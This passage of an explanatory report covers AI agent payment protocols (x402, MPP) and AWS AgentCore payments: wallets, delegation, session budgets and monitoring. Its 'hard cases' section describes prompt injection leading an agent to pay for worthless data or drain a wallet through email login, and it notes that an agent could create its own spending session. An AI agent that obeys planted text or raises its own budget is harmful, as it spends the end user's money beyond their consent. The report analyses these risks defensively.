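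MPP also lets the seller tie a price to the content of a request. Suppose an agent sends a 100-word text for translation and the server quotes one cent. The agent could then attach the one-cent payment to a 10,000-word text instead. To prevent this, the server can include in the Challenge a digest, which is a short code computed from the original text. The longer text would produce a different code, so the server would refuse it.

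#### Charges, sessions and subscriptions

MPP has three types of payment. A "charge" is a single payment, like "exact" in x402, and a "subscription" is a recurring fixed payment. A "session" is for an agent that makes many requests to the same seller.

At the start of a session, the buyer deposits money in an escrow contract, a blockchain program that holds it for the buyer and seller. According to Alchemy, a blockchain infrastructure company, the buyer then signs a voucher for each request without using the blockchain, and the seller periodically collects the total.

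A sample in the MPP software toolkit prices model output at $0.0001 per token in a session. Suppose an agent deposits $1, receives an answer of 2,000 tokens and signs a voucher for $0.20. After another 3,000 tokens, it signs a voucher for $0.50, which covers both answers and replaces the first. If the agent stops there, the seller collects $0.50 in one blockchain transaction, and the rest of the deposit returns to the wallet. Under "upto", the two answers would need two transactions.

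Sessions allow much lower prices. QuickNode, which sells access to blockchain data, charges $0.001 for a single request and $0.00001 for a request in a session, according to Dwellir. But if a Coinbase wallet signed each voucher, the $0.005 signing fee would be 500 times the price of the request.

Because a session is a payment channel, with a separate deposit for each seller, it suits an agent that buys repeatedly from one company.

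#### Cards as well as stablecoins

A seller using MPP can take stablecoins on Tempo or cards through Stripe. According to MPP's *Stripe* page, the same server can accept both. Visa (2026) published a specification for card payments on the day MPP launched. In a Stripe card payment, the agent passes on a Shared Payment Token, a substitute for the card number that works only for a particular seller and amount. Stripe's fixed fee makes cards unsuitable for very small payments.

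The wider choice makes it easier for software to misread prices. MPP amounts are in the currency's smallest unit, which is a cent for ordinary dollars and a millionth of a dollar for USDC. An amount of 5,000 is therefore $50 on a card but half a cent in USDC. Software that ignores the currency could be wrong by a factor of 10,000.

### How the two protocols differ

| | x402 | MPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
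| Payment methods | Mainly stablecoins on many blockchains | Stablecoins, cards and others |
| Who checks the payment | Usually a facilitator | The seller, by the rules of the payment method |
| Billing by use | "Upto" for one request, "batch-settlement" for many | Sessions |
| Link between payment and request | Depends on the scheme and extensions | Part of the core protocol |
| Who looks after it | x402 Foundation | Tempo and Stripe, with a draft at the IETF |

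MPP's own comparison of the two protocols recommends MPP by default, and x402 for sellers that want only blockchain payments. MPP's developers have an obvious interest in this advice. x402's designers would also dispute the description of their protocol as blockchain-only, because version 2 lets a seller name US dollars as the currency, and Reppel and colleagues say that facilitators for cards and bank transfers would fit the same format. But the version 2 specification gives detailed rules only for token transfers on Ethereum-type networks and Solana, so a seller that wants to take cards today has a clearer route with MPP.

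The choice between x402 and MPP matters little for a single fixed-price purchase. An "exact" payment in x402 corresponds to a "charge" in MPP, and MPP's toolkit lets one server offer both and accept either kind of proof. According to Cloudflare, MPP buyers can also pay existing x402 services. The two standards compete more over repeated purchases, where MPP sessions and x402's "batch-settlement" serve much the same purpose but are incompatible.

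### One AWS call for both

A developer supporting all of this alone would have to write code for two sets of headers, several kinds of signature and more than one blockchain. AWS offers a single call, ProcessPayment, to replace that code. The developer's software sends AWS the seller's terms and the identifiers of the wallet and payment session, and receives a payment proof in the right format.

Developers who use Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, don't have to write this call, because AWS's plugin detects the 402 reply, makes the payment and repeats the request. If the payment fails, the plugin pauses the agent so that the developer's code can respond, for example by switching to another wallet. Developers can also turn off automatic payment and have a person approve each purchase.

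AWS calls the service "protocol-agnostic" and says developers can integrate it once and pay any seller, whichever protocol the seller uses. When AWS added MPP in August, it promised that paying "any MPP-compatible service" would take no extra code.

The first claim is fair for developers who use AWS's ready-made integrations. It is less accurate for those who call ProcessPayment directly, because they have to specify whether the payment is x402 or MPP and supply the matching data. Their code also has to distinguish payment requests from quota errors, because ProcessPayment itself returns HTTP 402 when a developer exceeds an AWS usage quota.

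The promise about MPP is too broad. MPP sellers choose which payment methods to accept, and the wallets on MPP's list support different ones. Link's command-line wallet, for example, supports only card charges through Stripe, while Kite Passport pays in USDC on Tempo. AWS describes the Coinbase and Privy wallets in AgentCore payments as stablecoin wallets. If an MPP seller takes only cards, a wallet that holds only stablecoins can't pay it, even if AWS's software handles the messages correctly.

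Networks cause the same problem within x402. The buyer's software can accept an offer only if it supports both the scheme and the network, and API Evangelist counts specifications for at least eight kinds of network for the "exact" scheme alone. Suppose an end user has put $10 of USDC on Base into a wallet, and the agent finds a seller that charges two cents but accepts only USDC on Solana. The agent can't pay unless someone first moves money to Solana. By default, AWS's plugin prefers Solana and Base because their fees are low. This helps when a seller accepts several networks, but not when it accepts only one and the wallet has no money there.

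The wallet company can add its own conditions. Developers who connect to Coinbase through AWS Marketplace, AWS's software store, need an active subscription there. AWS refuses wallet operations without one, unless a temporary exemption for older accounts applies.

AWS has removed most of the programming work of supporting two protocols. Developers still have to decide which wallet to offer and which networks the end user should hold money on, and those decisions determine which sellers the agent can pay.

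## Wallets, keys and delegation: whose money the agent spends

In August, AWS wrote that end users can fund "their agent's wallet" with a credit card or USDC. But the agent doesn't own the wallet and never has its key. Four parties are involved:

- The end user owns the money and decides whether the agent may spend it.
- The developer has an account with the wallet provider, Coinbase or Privy, and holds the credentials for that account.
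- The wallet provider runs the system that stores the wallet's private key and signs with it.
- The agent asks for a payment and receives a payment proof.

AWS has no custody or control of the wallets, the money or the keys, according to AWS's *Fund the wallet and grant agent permissions*.

The Coinbase wallet behind a payment instrument probably belongs to the end user, although AWS's *Prerequisites for AgentCore payments* describes Coinbase as the option for "developer-managed wallets". Coinbase's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes the wallet as the end user's, and AWS's own setup requires the end user's permission, which a developer in control of the wallet wouldn't need. The ownership is easy to confuse because Coinbase also offers "API key wallets", which the developer's server controls, and its *Non-Custodial Wallets* lists agents as a common use for them.

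### What the developer sets up

The developer creates four records in AWS, usually in this order:

1. The credential provider stores the secrets that Coinbase or Privy issued to the developer.
2. The payment manager specifies how callers prove who they are, and which AWS role the service uses to fetch the secrets.
3. The payment connector links the manager to a credential provider, and so to Coinbase or Privy.
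4. The payment instrument represents one end user's wallet on one type of network. It contains an identifier, the wallet's details and a status, but not the wallet's private key.

AWS's *Create a Payment Manager and Connector* has developers create the manager before the credential provider. Either order works because only the connector needs both. With Coinbase's Quick Create, the connector comes before the credentials. According to AWS's *AgentCore payments quick start*, the connector waits until the developer signs in to Coinbase, and AWS then obtains and stores the secrets, so the developer never has to copy them by hand.

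AWS's *IAM roles for AgentCore payments* divides control over these records among four roles. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on.

| Role | What it can do |
| --- | --- |
| Administrator | Create, change and delete credential providers, managers and connectors |
| Agent developer | Create and delete instruments and payment sessions, but not pay |
| Payment execution | Pay within an existing session and read wallet balances |
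| Service role | Fetch the secrets when AgentCore payments needs them; not for human users |

AWS separates payment from session creation because a program with both permissions could give itself a larger budget and spend it. But this separation also depends on permissions elsewhere in the developer's account. AWS's sample setup lets any identity in the account take on the first three roles if its other permissions allow it, so one employee could have the powers of all three.

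### How the wallet signs without giving the agent a key

Coinbase issues the developer an API key for requests to its servers and a Wallet Secret for sensitive operations such as signing. Privy's equivalents are an App Secret and an authorization key. These credentials let the developer ask the provider to use the wallet's private key, which is separate from them. The developer can replace the credentials if they are stolen, but a blockchain provides no way to replace a stolen private key.

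Once the research agent's two-cent payment has passed the budget check, AWS gets it signed in three steps:

1. AgentCore payments obtains an access token for the payment manager's "workload identity", which identifies a piece of software in the way a login identifies a person.
2. It exchanges that token for one that the wallet provider accepts, using the call in AWS's *GetResourcePaymentToken*.
3. It sends the new token to the provider, which signs the payment. Only the signed proof goes back to the agent's software.

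The long-lived secrets stay in AWS Secrets Manager, an encrypted store. HKU SPACE's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, a copy of a post by Joshua Smith and Guy Bachar of AWS, describes the token from step 2 as bound to one payment session and good for one operation, so someone who copied it couldn't use it for a second payment.

Coinbase signs inside an enclave, an isolated part of a computer with no permanent storage, no outside network connection and no way for an administrator to log in. Coinbase's *Security* says the private key never leaves the enclave unencrypted. AWS supplies the machine and the Nitro technology the enclave runs on, but according to Coinbase, neither company can access the key.

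The developer's secrets are more exposed during setup. An AI coding assistant can follow AWS's instructions to create most of the records, and with the developer's AWS login it can do much more than the finished agent can. The procedure pauses so the developer can enter the provider's secrets separately, and Privy warns developers never to paste them into a chat.

### How AWS checks who is calling

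AWS also has to verify that a payment request comes from software with permission to make it. The developer chooses between two verification methods for each payment manager.

To sign an AWS request, the caller uses a secret key from AWS to compute a signature and sends the signature without the key. AWS repeats the calculation and then looks up what that caller may do.

With OAuth, the caller logs in to an identity service, such as Okta or Amazon's Cognito, and receives a signed token that identifies them. AWS checks that the token comes from the service the developer named and is meant for this application. The developer can also require the token to contain other details, such as a particular customer number. Someone who steals the token can use it until it expires, whereas a stolen request signature covers only one request.

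The methods also differ in how AWS learns which end user is paying. With OAuth, AWS takes the user's identity from the token, according to its deep dive. In AWS's examples with request signatures, the developer's code supplies the user's identifier as ordinary text, so that code must ensure that one customer's request never specifies another customer's wallet.

### Coinbase and Privy compared

With either provider, the developer sends AWS the end user's email address and a choice of network, and AWS has the provider create a wallet. The new wallet is empty, and the agent can't spend from it yet.

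| | Coinbase | Privy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's credentials | Quick Create or manual | Manual |
| Page where the end user manages the wallet | Coinbase's WalletHub, or a version the developer hosts | A page the developer hosts, based on Privy's sample code |
| Buying USDC by card | Through Coinbase | Through Stripe |
| Wallets the permission covers | Those the end user selects | Both the Ethereum-type and the Solana wallet |
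| How long the permission lasts | 7, 30, 60 or 90 days | Until someone withdraws it |

Coinbase is easier for the developer, who can send the end user a link without hosting anything. Its time limit also makes it safer for people who try an agent once and forget about it. Privy takes more work but gives the developer control over the page the end user sees.

#### Putting money in

Both providers accept cards, Apple Pay, Google Pay, US bank transfers, and USDC from another wallet or an exchange, though Privy notes that the options vary by region. The end user types the card number into the provider's page, so it never reaches the agent. Card purchases don't work on test networks, where developers instead get free test tokens from Circle.

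Smith and Bachar write that the end user funds the wallet and then authorises the agent. Privy's instructions reverse these steps. The order makes little difference, because payments fail until the end user has done both.

Coinbase advertises that US-based developers can earn rewards of 3.6% on balances in its non-custodial wallets. If the rate is annual and 1,000 end users each kept $20 in their wallets, the developer would earn $720 a year on the users' money. This gives developers a reason to encourage large balances, although small ones are safer for end users.

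#### Giving the agent permission

On Coinbase's page, the end user selects one or more wallets and a duration, which defaults to 30 days. On Privy's, the user presses "Connect agent" and then "Give access", which adds the developer's authorization key to each wallet as a permitted signer. If the user skips this step, the payment fails with the error "Delegation not completed".

Smith and Bachar say that the agent must have "explicit, scoped permission, not a blanket grant", and they call Coinbase's version "Spend Permissions". Coinbase's *Delegated Signing* describes a permission that covers certain accounts until a certain time. It has no list of sellers and no maximum amount, although the name "Spend Permissions" suggests a maximum. While the permission lasts, the developer's server can sign any transaction and send tokens to any address. Privy says that AgentCore payments has no lists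 of approved recipients either.

An end user who wants the agent to spend $1 from a wallet containing $20 gives the developer's credentials access to all $20. The $1 limit is set in the payment session, and AWS enforces it only on requests that pass through AWS.

### Whether the wallet is self-custodial

An embedded wallet is a wallet that a developer builds into an app. Its owner logs in with an email address or a social media account and doesn't have to write down a recovery phrase. The owner of a self-custodial wallet controls its keys, whereas in an ordinary exchange account the exchange controls the keys and owes the customer a balance.

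AWS gives two accounts of who holds the keys to the wallets in AgentCore payments. Smith and Bachar write that "The end user holds the keys", but elsewhere in the same post that the wallet provider holds them. The second account is closer to how Coinbase's system works. Coinbase keeps the private key in its enclave, while the end user's phone or computer has a separate, temporary secret that authorises requests to use the key. The end user can also export the private key, but the developer can't.

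Companies define "self-custodial" differently. Privy uses the term for a wallet that a user owns directly, and gives that user a temporary authorization key at each login. Circle uses it when the user's device holds a share of the wallet's key.

The term is fair as a description of ownership. The end user can withdraw the money and cancel the agent's permission at any time, and with Coinbase can also export the private key. But the term is misleading if it suggests that only the end user can move the money. The arrangement is more like a bank account whose owner has given someone else signing authority. That person can empty the account until the owner cancels the authority.

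### Four hard cases

#### Someone breaks into the developer's AWS account

Suppose a developer has 1,000 end users. Each has $20 in a wallet, an active delegation and an open session with one dollar left to spend. (The figures are invented.) The possible loss depends on what the attacker gets:

| What the attacker controls | Largest possible loss |
| --- | --- |
| Payment execution role | $1,000, the money left in open sessions |
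| Payment execution and agent developer roles | $20,000, through new sessions with larger budgets |
| The secrets from Coinbase or Privy | $20,000, outside AWS's limits and payment logs |

An attacker with the payment execution role could invent a payment request that names their own address as the seller's. AWS's sample policy doesn't let this role list sessions or instruments, so the attacker would have to get each one's identifier some other way. The actual loss might therefore be much less than $1,000.

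A leak of the provider's secrets would do the most damage. Coinbase tells developers that the credentials in the credential provider also work directly with Coinbase's own software, including for sending money. AWS warns that anyone who obtains the Privy secrets could bypass AWS's budget and audit controls, and recommends a rule that lets only the service role read them. That rule stops an attacker with limited access, but one with full administrator rights could change it.

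AWS also recommends replacing the Privy secrets every 90 days. This limits the damage from an old, unnoticed leak, but an attacker who has just stolen the secrets could empty the wallets within minutes. With Coinbase, permission expires after 30 days by default, so someone who tried the agent in January and accepted the default is safe from a theft in March. A Privy user who tried it in January would still be at risk in March if they had left money in the wallet and forgotten to withdraw permission.

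#### The agent is deceived, but the credentials are safe

Suppose hidden text on a web page leads the research agent to spend 90 cents on "verified prices" from a seller whose data is worthless. The request comes from the right software, the delegation is active and the price is within the session's one-dollar limit, so AgentCore payments has the payment signed and the customer loses 90 cents.

Hiding the card number and private key from the agent doesn't prevent this purchase, but it does keep the agent from revealing them, and the session caps the loss. Developers can also restrict which paid tools an agent may use, through rules that AWS applies to calls passing through Gateway. But the agent in AWS's quick start has a general tool for requesting any web address, and the rules don't apply if it contacts a seller directly.

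An agent that can read the end user's email is more dangerous, because Coinbase lets people log in with an emailed one-time code. A deceived agent might be able to log in as the end user and send the whole balance elsewhere. Developers can avoid this by keeping mailbox access and payments in separate agents.

#### The end user withdraws permission in the middle of a task

Coinbase checks for an active delegation before each operation, so once the delegation ends, the agent's next request for a signature fails. Privy says that when an app removes the permitted signers from a Privy wallet, only the user can transact. The agent keeps the data it has already bought, but if that is only half of what it needs, the customer may have paid for an analysis the agent can't finish.

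A payment signed a few seconds before the end user revokes permission can still go through, because the facilitator checks the signature, the time limit and the balance, but not the delegation. AWS's sample terms set a five-minute limit, so a seller might collect the money minutes after the permission was revoked. To stop the payment, the end user would have to move the money out of the wallet first.

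Coinbase users can also withdraw permission for one wallet and overlook another. If a user withdraws it only for the Base wallet, software with access to both the Base and Solana wallets can keep paying from the Solana wallet.

#### The wallet provider refuses to act

Coinbase checks transfers against the US government's sanctions list and blocks any to a listed address. The agent can still pay other sellers. If Coinbase stopped signing altogether, because of an outage or a suspended account, no payments could be made from the wallet. AWS couldn't sign instead, because it doesn't have the key.

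An end user who had already exported the private key from Coinbase could load it into another wallet and move the money. Anyone who hadn't would need Coinbase's login and enclave, which might be what had stopped working. If Circle blocks the wallet's address in the USDC contract, nobody can move the USDC held there, even with an exported key.

Developers can prepare by adding both Coinbase and Privy connectors to one payment manager. The agent could then switch providers, but only if the end user had already funded and authorised a second wallet.

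## Payment sessions: how the spending limit is enforced

A delegation opens the whole wallet, so to hold the agent to a smaller sum, such as the one dollar allowed for the research job, the developer creates a payment session. AWS's *Create a payment session* defines this as a payment context with an expiry time and, optionally, a spending budget. Once the session has expired or the agent has used up the budget, AgentCore payments denies further payments in that session. (An MPP session, in which the buyer deposits money for one seller, is something else.)

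The developer's software creates the session before the agent starts and gives the agent the session's identifier. The developer must set an expiry time between 15 minutes and eight hours, according to AWS's *CreatePaymentSession*. If an agent finishes in two minutes, its session therefore stays open for at least 13 more unless the developer deletes it. A task that takes longer than eight hours needs a second session.

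The spending limit is optional, which is easy to miss in AWS's blog posts. In August, AWS wrote that a session has two "configurable caps", one on spending and one on time. If a developer doesn't set a spending cap, only the expiry time and the money in the wallet limit what the agent can spend.

According to AWS, the agent can't extend its session, and apparently the developer can't either. AWS's *Observability with Amazon CloudWatch* lists four operations on sessions (create, retrieve, list and delete), and none changes an existing session. To allow more spending, the developer has to create a new one.

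### How a session differs from other limits

AgentCore payments does the arithmetic for the spending limit in ordinary code outside the model. If a developer instead wrote "don't spend more than one dollar" in the agent's instructions, the model would probably comply most of the time, but it might add up its purchases wrongly or follow hidden text on a web page that tells it to ignore the limit. Smith and Bachar write that prompt injection (text planted to mislead a model) can't lift the cap because the arithmetic happens outside the model.

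The wallet balance is also a firm limit, but all of the end user's sessions share it. If the wallet contains $20, two sessions with $15 limits can't spend $30 between them unless the user adds money.

Session limits don't enforce a company's monthly budget, which covers many tasks. An agent that starts a new $5 session every hour can spend $120 a day without exceeding any session's limit. At that rate, it could pass a $1,000 monthly budget on the ninth day.

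### Reserve, process, then commit or roll back

The simplest way to enforce a budget is to check each payment against the money left and subtract the payment once it goes through. This fails when an agent makes several payments at once. AWS gives the example of a travel agent program that books a flight, a hotel and a car at the same time from one budget.

Suppose a session has $10 left and two $6 payments arrive almost together:

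| | Plain balance check | Reservation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First payment arrives | $10 left, so $6 passes | $6 set aside, $4 left |
| Second payment arrives before the first has finished | Still $10 left, so $6 passes | $4 left, so $6 fails |
| Total signed | $12 | $6 |

AgentCore payments uses reservation, in three phases:

1. It checks the amount against the remaining budget and deducts it in one indivisible ("atomic") step, so no other payment can read the old balance in between.
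2. It sends the payment to Coinbase or Privy for a signature.
3. If that succeeds, it commits the deduction, which makes it final. If it fails, it rolls the deduction back, and the money becomes available again.

Reserving budget can also cause AgentCore payments to refuse a payment that would have fit. If the wallet company fails to sign the first $6 payment, the budget returns to $10, but AgentCore payments has already refused the second payment, so the agent has to request it again.

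*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested the same fault in a program where several sub-agents spent from a shared budget. Without proper coordination, the sub-agents exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. With a lock, which makes them take turns checking the budget and deducting from it, they never exceeded it in 30 runs. Two other safe designs did equally well. The test involved model-usage costs and didn't use AWS's software, but it shows that the problem is real and that a standard technique fixes it.

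Some agent budgets work differently. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a session budget for model usage on its developer platform, but an agent's last request can cross the cap before the session pauses. A small overrun may be tolerable on a usage bill. It would be worse for purchases, because the last one could be as expensive as a hotel room.

### AWS's research assistant

In AWS's main worked example, an analyst asks an agent to compare Amazon's stock with industry benchmarks. The developer's software creates a session with a $10.00 limit, and the agent buys from three sellers:

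| Purchase | Price | Budget left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of session | | $10.00 |
| Financial data query | $0.50 | $9.50 |
| Supply-chain report | $1.20 | $8.30 |
| Benchmark dataset | $0.80 | $7.50 |

Each purchase goes through the three phases separately. The agent spends $2.50, and the unused $7.50 never leaves the analyst's wallet, because a session budget is only a number in AWS's records.

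If the limit were $2.00, any two of the purchases would fit within it, but not all three. If the agent requested them together, AgentCore payments would refuse whichever arrived last. If that were the benchmark dataset, the analyst would have paid $1.70 for an analysis that can't include the comparison. The agent would do better to find out all three prices first and decide what it can do without. AWS's plugin for Strands Agents helps by giving the agent a tool that retrieves the session's budget, status and expiry time.

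### When a payment counts against the budget

A payment uses up budget when the wallet signs it, even though the seller may collect the money later or not at all. AWS's developer guide lists the steps in this order: validate the request, check the budget, sign, and return the proof. AWS promises to restore the budget if signing fails, but it describes no later step in which it learns whether the payment went through on the blockchain.

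So if a seller never collects a signed ten-cent payment, the end user keeps the ten cents, but the session's budget is still ten cents lower. This is safer for the user, but an agent that deals with unreliable sellers may run out of budget while the wallet still has plenty of money.

The "upto" scheme makes this effect larger. AWS doesn't specify how much of the session budget an "upto" payment uses, but it probably uses the full ceiling, even if the seller charges less. AgentCore payments has to check the budget before the seller has calculated the charge, so it can guarantee the limit only by reserving the full ceiling. The response from AWS's ProcessPayment call has no field for the final charge, and AWS mentions returning money to the budget only when a payment fails.

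The seller of model output has a ceiling of $0.10 per request. If each answer costs $0.003, a one-dollar session would run out after ten answers, when the end user had spent three cents. Developers who use "upto" should probably base the session limit on the sellers' ceilings rather than the expected cost. Khan's software has the same problem because its default method reserves four to six times the actual cost of a model call. It returns the excess once the model company reports the real usage.

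### Repeated calls

Suppose the agent's software requests a 50-cent payment and loses its connection before the reply arrives. The wallet may have already signed the payment, so if the software tries again, the end user might pay twice.

ProcessPayment has an optional field, clientToken, that lets AWS recognise a repeated call. It holds an identifier chosen by the developer's code. AWS treats a second call with the same token as a repeat of the first, not a new payment. Programmers call this idempotency. But the sample code from AWS generates a new random token each time it runs. If a developer's code retried a failed call by running the same lines again, it would send a different token, and AWS couldn't recognise the repeat. To be protected, the developer has to save the token and reuse it.

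*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system with a second safeguard. The seller gives each payment request a reference number, and APEX rejects any further payment once the buyer has paid for that reference, even under a new token. The terms in AWS's x402 sample have no such number, though an MPP Challenge has an identifier.

Neither method helps when the model itself decides to buy the same data twice, because the agent makes a new request, the seller sends new terms, and the payment software processes the second purchase like any other.

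### No separate limit for a user or an agent

In AWS's technical reference, *SessionLimits* has a single field, the maximum amount for the session. Each session belongs to one user, but AWS doesn't describe any limit on the total across that user's sessions, so a user with three open $5 sessions could spend $15. AWS's other descriptions are broader. Its overview promises budget controls "at both user and agent levels", and its deep dive mentions limits at the "session level or user level".

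Agents don't have separate limits either. A developer can supply an agent's name when creating a session or making a payment, but AWS uses it only for monitoring. Several agents can share one session and its budget. A developer can limit each agent by giving it its own session. To set a daily limit for each user, the developer has to add up that user's sessions in their own code before creating another.

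The session also has no maximum for a single purchase, so an agent can spend the entire $10 at once. Gateway's rules on paid tools can also restrict a call's parameters, but AWS relies on the session to limit spending. MPP's documentation similarly lists permitted tools, budget and time as things to control, and tells developers to use the controls of their chosen payment method.

### Who creates the session

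The developer's software, not the end user, creates the session, normally under a role that AWS forbids from making payments. So a customer who sets a one-dollar limit for a piece of research relies on the developer to pass that limit to AWS.

According to AWS's quick start, developers can also automate this step by setting a default spending limit, $5.00 in the example, and having the command-line tool create or reuse a session whenever someone runs the agent. This is convenient for testing, but in production, running the agent again may make another $5 available.

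Replacing sessions automatically can defeat the spending limit. When a payment fails because of a problem with the session, AWS's sample code switches to another session and has the agent retry. That is sensible if the session expired halfway through a task. But if the developer's code creates a new session every time the session's budget runs out, only the wallet balance limits what the agent can spend.

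An agent that can run code might also create its own session if the developer follows the quick start on one computer and uses the same AWS login to create sessions and run the agent.

### What the limit guarantees

If the developer sets a spending limit for a session, the payments signed in that session can't add up to more than the limit. The limit applies only to payments that go through AWS, so it wouldn't stop a thief who has the wallet company's secrets. It applies however the model behaves, which makes it much stronger than an instruction in the prompt.

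The spending limit restricts only the total. Within the $10 budget, the research assistant could buy the same 50-cent query twenty times. It could pay $9 for a report that another seller offers for $1.20, or buy data that has nothing to do with Amazon. AgentCore payments would approve any of these purchases, since each fits the budget.

The size of the limit therefore determines how much money an agent can waste. The research assistant needed $2.50, so the $10 limit left $7.50 that it could have wasted, while a $3 limit would have left 50 cents. The deep dive's sample code sets a $100 limit for the session that buys its half-cent joke, enough to buy 20,000 of them. Smith and Bachar recommend starting with a small budget and raising it as the agent proves reliable. This is good advice when the developer can estimate the cost of a task, but it is harder to follow for open-ended research, where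 a tight limit may stop the agent after it has spent most of the money and before it has a useful answer.

### Records of what the agent spent

AWS produces three kinds of record, which developers can read in CloudWatch, its monitoring service, and related tools:

- Metrics are running figures, such as the amount spent, the number of active sessions, and how many payments succeeded or failed.
- Logs contain an entry for each call to the service.
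- Traces show the steps of a single request and how long each took. For a payment, they include the amount, the session's total and remaining budget, the seller's blockchain address and, if the developer supplied it, the agent's name.

The research assistant would produce three payment traces, showing remaining budgets of $9.50, $8.30 and $7.50. If it had bought the same query twenty times, a developer could see twenty payments of 50 cents to one address. According to the post on HKU SPACE, the payments also appear in a timeline with the agent's tool calls and model calls, so the developer can see what the agent was doing when it paid. Developers can also set an alarm for unusually fast spending, but it goes off only after some of the money has been spent.

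AWS describes all this as automatic, and developers don't have to write code to produce the records, but they do have to turn on log delivery and tracing for each payment manager. If they skip that step and later investigate a strange charge, they may find totals but no record of the individual payments.

Developers can break the spending metric down by agent name or currency but not by end user, so they have to work out a per-user total from the traces, using the wallet or session identifier. The records show the seller as a blockchain address, so developers can't tell which company was paid unless they already know whose address it is. AWS's payment status covers a payment only up to the wallet's signature, so a "successful" payment in these figures is probably one that the wallet signed. Developers have to check the blockchain to confirm that the seller collected the money.

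### Evidence that agents overspend

Khan collected reports of agents that ran up larger bills than their users intended. These bills were for using language models, not for purchases from sellers, but the usual causes, such as an agent that keeps retrying a failed step, would also make an agent with a wallet pay repeatedly.

Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Of 167 candidate reports from 2023 to 2026, Khan kept 110 and classified 63 of those as confirmed incidents. The rest were mostly requests for a missing budget feature, or maintainers' statements that their project lacked one. A second person classified the reports independently and agreed with Khan on 89% of them. They disagreed most often about whether a report described a fault or requested a feature, so the figure of 63 is somewhat uncertain.

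A single user reported the largest loss, about $2,150. If the agent had been spending that money on purchases in one payment session with the quick start's $5 limit, it would have had to stop at $5.

The catalogue can't show how common such incidents are because, as Khan acknowledges, its projects were chosen partly for their reported failures. As a check, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without searching for failures and found possible incidents in 12. Only one person classified this second group, often from little more than the title and first comment of a report. The evidence is enough to say that overspending recurs across many independent projects, but not to estimate the risk for any one agent.

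APEX tested the remedy. Uddin and colleagues simulated a seller that charged $10 per request and compared agents with and without a spending policy. The policy allowed at most $10 per request and $100 per day. They ran six scenarios twice each, with simulated payments on a single computer. The spending figures they report match one run of each scenario:

| Scenario | Requests | Spent without policy | Spent with policy |
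| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal use | 20 | $200 | $100 |
| Overspending | 15 | $150 | $100 |
| Reuse of an old payment token | 10 | $100 | $100 |
| Forged payment token | 10 | $0 | $0 |
| Token close to expiry | 5 | $50 | $50 |
| Repeated payment call | 5 | $50 | $50 |
| Total | 65 | $550 | $400 |

Uddin and colleagues present the 27% cut in spending as the policy's main benefit. Of the $150 saved, $100 came from the "normal" scenario, where the policy refused half of the requests. The other $50 came from the "overspending" scenario, even though the agent tried to spend less there than it did in the normal one. The $10 limit per request had no effect, because every request cost exactly $10.

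The 27% also depends on the numbers chosen. With a daily limit of $50, the same agents would have spent $250, a saving of 55%, and the policy would have refused three-quarters of the normal requests. APEX shows that a program can hold an agent to a fixed sum. It offers no evidence that the refused purchases were the wasteful ones, and a limit based only on dollar amounts cannot distinguish wasteful purchases from useful ones.

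## Finding sellers and choosing what to buy

How well an agent spends its budget depends on which sellers it finds and which offers it accepts. AgentCore payments helps the agent find sellers, but the developer's code or the language model has to choose among them.

### What agents can buy

In August, AWS described customers making four kinds of purchase but gave no prices. The data and model prices below are for comparable purchases and come from *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), which gave AI agents small budgets to buy information. The page price is Cloudflare's example from *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, Ridgely and Papper).

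| What is for sale | Customer case | Price of a comparable purchase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data and research | Heurist AI buys data for financial research | $0.0075 for market data, $0.01 for a web search |
| Paywalled pages | Anchor Browser's customers send agents to paid pages | $0.01 per request |
| Model output | SpreadX buys it through BlockRun | $0.015 to $2.69 per research question, depending on the model |
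| Hotel rooms | Travala takes bookings through its MCP servers | The room rate |

Heurist AI and Anchor Browser are on the buying side. BlockRun is a seller that lets agents call models from many companies and pay for each call. According to AWS, this lets developers switch to a cheaper model without managing a key and a subscription for each company.

Travala offers 2.2 million properties, but spending limits designed for data don't suit its bookings. A session budget large enough for a hypothetical $150 room would also cover 15,000 one-cent data requests. A developer whose agent both books rooms and buys data would do better to open a separate session for the booking.

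### How website owners charge agents

An agent can find a paid page without a catalogue by following a link and receiving a 402 reply. On June 15, 2026, AWS (2026) gave website owners a way to send these replies without writing their own payment software. The feature works for sites that use CloudFront, AWS's network for delivering web pages from computers near the reader. It is part of AWS WAF, a firewall that filters requests before they reach a site, and costs nothing beyond the usual WAF charges.

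WAF handles the x402 exchange in place of the seller's server, according to AWS's *How AI traffic monetization works* and *AI traffic monetization*. It checks each request against the owner's rules in order of priority and returns HTTP 402 if a matching rule has the action "Monetize". When the agent sends a signed payment, WAF verifies it, fetches the page, has a facilitator settle the payment and then delivers the page.

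Owners can receive USDC on Base or Solana in a wallet they manage themselves, according to The Defiant. In June, AWS said support for Stripe and MPP was coming soon.

Owners can also charge different visitors different prices. For example, a publisher might charge a verified search crawler less than an unknown agent or a crawler that collects training data. WAF can recognise some visitors by Web Bot Auth, in which a bot signs its requests to prove who runs it. Because prices can vary by visitor, a page may have no single correct price for a buyer to check a quote against.

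Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway does much the same for sites on Cloudflare's network. The company's "pay per crawl" trial covered only crawlers reading web pages, but the new gateway can charge any caller for a page, dataset, API or MCP tool. Lohe and colleagues planned for rules such as one cent per request to a premium part of an API, or up to $2 for an image, depending on the computing required. Instead of refusing visitors who haven't logged in, a site could also let them pay per request, while customers with accounts carried on as before.

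In AWS's August post, Cloudflare's chief strategy officer, Stephanie Cohen, said that businesses using AgentCore could pay for resources behind the gateway "on day one". Six weeks later, the gateway was in a closed beta for buyers and sellers in the United States, and Cloudflare planned to make it widely available by early 2027, according to Grigera Naón's *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (2026). So there can't have been many such resources when AWS published its post. The first sellers included Stocktwits, Ceramic.ai and Cloudflare's own AI Gateway (Cloudflare, *Monetization Gateway beta*, 2026).

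According to InfoQ (2026), both systems check payment on the delivery network's computers, so the site's own server never handles an unpaid request. Both also use Coinbase's facilitator, so if an agent on AgentCore with a Coinbase wallet buys an article from a CloudFront site, AWS and Coinbase serve both the buyer and the seller.

### How an agent searches the Bazaar

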